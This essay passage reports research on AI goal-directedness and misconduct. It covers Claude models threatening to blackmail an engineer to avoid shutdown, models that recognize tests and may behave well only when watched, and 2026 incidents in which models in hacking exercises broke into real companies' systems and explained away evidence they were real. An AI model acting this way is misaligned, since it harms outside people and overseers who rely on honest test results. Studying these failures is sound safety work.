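Suppose the mouse finds the cheese 80 percent of the time. If its nose isn't good enough to do better, its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1, although it scores only 0.19 on the other measure. If it could find the cheese 95 percent of the time, its score is 0.3/0.45 = 0.67. Unlike a plain success rate, this score distinguishes a lack of skill from a lack of effort.

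Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could achieve by testing it on parts of a task. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block's height had a random error of about 10 percent, but the model could measure as often as it liked. They separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate how well it could have chosen blocks for the tower. With five blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high, on average a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimeters and the two tallest make one of 17.5. The score is the model's improvement over a random pair divided by the improvement it could have achieved. If a model could have reached 17.3 centimeters but built only 16.4, its score would be 1.4/2.3 = 0.61.

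A study in the spring of 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Most were not fully goal-directed, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it took only one per block and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

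The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. But a low score may have other causes. A model may not see how to combine its skills, although judging by the logs, these models usually did. Its developers may also have trained it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and it may be pursuing those aims at the expense of the tower. A low score is therefore evidence only about its pursuit of the stated goal.

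Nobody has calculated this score for GPT-OSS-20B on the grids. A tester could separately measure how well the model locates the goal, recognizes walls and follows a given route, then simulate how well it should do on the whole task. This would show more directly than a probe's blurred map whether the model's mistakes reflect a lack of ability.

### Can anyone measure a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well some formal model fits a system. One problem is how precisely to specify a goal, as in their tennis example. Another arises when every action leads to the same result. If a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, an observer cannot tell whether it was trying to get there.

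Other agents make the calculation harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the number of possible strategies quickly becomes unmanageable. This is a serious practical obstacle for realistic groups of agents, but it doesn't affect a single model crossing a grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also skeptical about looking inside. Different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe that works in one may fail in another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse searches for cheese while representing only "something yellow". To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned.

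This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. Separately trained networks can store the same solution in very different arrangements of weights, so a classifier may find no pattern common to them. A probe trained on a single network's activity can work without such a pattern. Bush and colleagues' probes worked within one Sokoban agent, and their interventions showed that the agent used the information the probes had found.

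The best reply to the broader argument is that a measurement can depend on a framework and still be objective once someone has chosen one. Speed depends on what it is measured against, but two people who agree on that will get the same answer. Likewise, once testers have specified the goal, the outcomes that count and the situations to include, others can repeat the measurement and check whether it predicts what the system does next. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this practical use, and they ask researchers to state their assumptions clearly and apply the measures only where appropriate.

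Their objection about precision still matters for the grid study. The goals "reach G" and "do what the prompt asks" predicted the same moves in every grid, so neither score could have distinguished them. A tester could tell them apart by keeping the same grid but telling the model to avoid G and reach another square.

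## Language models' conduct outside the situations they were trained for

Companies train language models both to complete tasks and to behave well. For example, a model should refuse to help with a crime and should not deceive the people it works for. Developers can train a model on only a small share of the situations it will face, and it may learn either a script for those situations or something that carries over to new ones.

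The good conduct of Anthropic's Claude 4 models did not carry over reliably to situations unlike their training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of these models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Researchers placed the models in fictional companies, where the models could read and send email on their own. In one scenario, the models learned that an engineer who was about to shut them down was having an affair, and some threatened to expose him.

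In another scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong, so the model's good conduct depended partly on an irrelevant cue.

### Practicing for the test or giving advice

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The model's initial training took place before the blackmail scenario was published, so that training could not have included the published scenario.

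The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it much more.

The researchers then tried quite different material. A person faces the dilemma, perhaps because breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal, and asks the model for advice. The model has no tools and faces no temptation itself. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

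| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises people on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods did equally well here, but not on a separate automated audit that looks for a wider range of misconduct. Practice on similar scenarios did not reduce misconduct in that audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had practiced on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.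 Practice can therefore make a model look safer than it is, because it improves the test score more than the conduct the test is supposed to measure.

Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to follow its constitution more closely. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the model was trained on the dilemmas without this step, it still misbehaved 19 percent of the time. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

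These results are good evidence against a script tied to the test scenarios, but they don't rule out a more general routine, such as "list the options, reject any that involve threats or deceit, and take what is left". Such a routine would work in many situations the model had never seen. It would fail where an action that looks ordinary causes harm, so a better test of whether a model cares about avoiding harm would use such cases.

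Jack Lindsey (2026), who leads work on interpretability at Anthropic, was less optimistic about current methods. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice experiment, which shows only that carefully chosen material can carry over to particular tests.

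In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about the values they were meant to have, then on examples of good behavior. Two models given the same examples could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen. As with the proxy goals in the games, the examples alone did not determine what the models learned.

### When a model recognizes the test

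A model has reason to suspect a setup if it learns from one batch of emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having a secret affair. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that such suspicion may be unavoidable because many of the risks that testers study arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models.

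Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's conversations is a test, and that a scene like this occurs in one test in 100 but only one real conversation in ten million. The odds that a model facing the scene is in a test are then about 100 to 1. The strangeness that makes a situation useful to testers is also evidence to the model that it is being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can recognize tests. They asked nine leading models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual measure for this task is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model had worked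 as an agent.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested, each company's newest was its best at recognizing tests, although all three have since released newer models. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the transcripts and questions differ. Many of the tests were short quiz questions, so the scores do not measure how often a model would recognize a staged moral dilemma.

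Both studies asked the models directly. That shows roughly the most they can recognize, but a model at work may never consider whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite evidence that some models do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned that it might be in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of experiments, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Models may also recognize a test without writing about it.

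A model that recognizes a test can pass it by following the script "behave well in situations that look like tests", which training on test-like scenarios might easily produce. But it can also pass in pursuit of the goal the test was meant to reveal. If a model has a goal its developers would not allow, behaving well while they are watching helps it pursue that goal, because they might otherwise retrain it.

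Test results can be badly misleading when a model behaves differently in tests it recognizes. Suppose a model recognizes 95 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 20 percent of the time when it thinks a situation is real. Testers will see misconduct in 1 percent of trials, while users in the same situations will see it in 20 percent.

An experimenter can find out whether recognizing a test affects a model's conduct by keeping the scenario the same and changing only that recognition. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers did this by altering a model's internal activity, and the model's conduct changed.

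An experimenter could instead distinguish a script from a hidden goal by keeping the test easy to recognize and changing what depends on the result. The experimenter might tell the model in one version that its developers will retrain it if it misbehaves, and in another that nobody will use the result. A model following a script for tests should behave equally well in both versions, while a model protecting a hidden goal has less reason to behave well in the second, if it believes what it was told.

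Recognizing a test can also lead to misconduct. If a model thinks that nothing around it is real, it may conclude that its actions cannot hurt anyone.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which this kind of conclusion may have played a part. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

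| Model | What it did | How it described the outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public repository and entered a real company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outsider's system after its assigned target had shut down | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
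| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's system after trying in vain to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, hidden what they did or pursued goals beyond the assigned task.

Nobody had planned these situations, so the models could not have recognized them as tests of their conduct. The response that would have suited a simulation was wrong here, and the models could have stopped instead. However, they had received false information, so they may have acted wrongly because they were mistaken about their circumstances.

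In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic wrote that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September 9, Anthropic considered that account too simple because it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

### A false belief about the surroundings

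If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should stop them. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts at key points and letting the models continue from there.

Opus 4.7's behavior comes closest to a simple mistake, though the mistake was about permission. Asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89 percent of the time, but 75 percent of the time it also said that it was authorized to access the company's system. With the unedited transcript, it continued to interact with the target in about 69 percent of the repeated runs. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67 percent). A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered the figure to 23 percent, and in most of those runs the model only read. A clear prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. The model was negligent, since it raised the question of permission in only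 1.5 percent of the repeated runs, but it usually stopped when told that access was forbidden.

The explanation fits Mythos 5 less well. Researchers inserted evidence that the systems were real just as the model was about to commit to its plan. It then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, roughly as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs.

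Mythos 5 could also interpret the evidence correctly. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident without the preceding transcript, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion after only 1 percent of its actions. So if it did hold a false belief, a lack of information was not the reason.

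Anthropic's researchers also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated, the translation described them as real. The translations sometimes contain fabrications, and Anthropic calls this evidence weak. As with the probes on the grid, the information may also have been present without influencing what the model did.

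A separate incident with Mythos 5 occurred in AISI's own exercises, for which AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that no one could be hurt cannot explain those attacks, unless being asked changed the model's view.

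### Persistence in the assigned goal

Much of the behavior in the transcripts looks like pursuit of the flag. Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions to get past a series of obstacles, and changed its methods whenever they failed. A fixed sequence of steps would not have kept working that long. The research model provides more specific evidence, because it kept pursuing the goal after giving up one means of reaching it. When researchers showed it only unambiguous signs that the systems were real, it never attacked them, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

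However, in another version of the exercise, the research model's instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during the actual incident, but the quit command did not work. Both models may have kept searching for the flag because they were trying to do what the exercise required and had no way to quit.

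### A habit from training

Developers train models in many simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore tend to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that nothing was real, and it was correct that the environment was simulated. A habit of assuming a simulation would explain why the model interpreted the evidence as it did, even if it chose its actions to pursue a goal.

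But the behavior became less common as training went on, so training does not appear to have steadily reinforced it. The recklessness also occurred outside hacking exercises. In simulated programming and data tasks that a model could not complete within its permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to leave it in 59 percent of runs.

Anthropic had left some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, including impossible tasks in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. A version trained with more exercises of this kind reasoned with less bias in simulated tests, averaging 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is what one would expect if the original training had taught the model to persist too much, but it doesn't show whether the model persisted out of habit or because it valued completing the task too highly.

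Another result suggests a habit that forms during a single run, but does not clearly favor that explanation over goal pursuit. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three turns of its own activity came in between. Its recent actions apparently led it to resume what it had been doing. However, a model pursuing the flag might also return to its plan as the reminder became less recent.

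### What would separate the explanations

The three explanations can overlap, but they make different predictions if an experimenter leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged and adds one piece of information:

| What the model learns | Persistence in the goal | Habit | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems are real and belong to outsiders | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Someone has already found the flag, so finding it again is worth nothing | Stops | Continues | Stops |

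The column for false belief assumes that the model wants the flag but would not knowingly harm outsiders to get it. The second row applies outcome devaluation to the exercise by telling the model that the flag has lost its value. The offer to quit without penalty is similar, but unlike that news, it also gives the model permission to stop.

The model has to accept the information, and Mythos 5 was good at explaining evidence away. An experimenter should therefore check the model's understanding in a separate copy of the run, since asking in the same run might change what the model does. Starting some runs from the beginning would also help, because a model may continue harmful actions simply because the transcript already contains hundreds of them.

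On the existing evidence, a mistaken belief about permission explains much of what Opus 4.7 did. Persistence in the assigned task better explains what Mythos 5 did, perhaps helped by a habit of assuming that its surroundings are simulated. The research model falls somewhere between the two. It stopped on its own when it recognized a real company, but when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

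Repeating the exercise in simulation again raises the problem that models may recognize it as a test. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice that they are being tested.

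Anthropic reports one result that favors training. The newer models were less likely to do serious harm even when they had concluded that nothing was real. But a model may believe that its surroundings are simulated and also suspect that someone is judging it, which would give it a reason to behave well that it lacks in ordinary use. Records of ordinary work would be better evidence, particularly records of tasks that nobody designed as a test and that turned out to be impossible within the rules.
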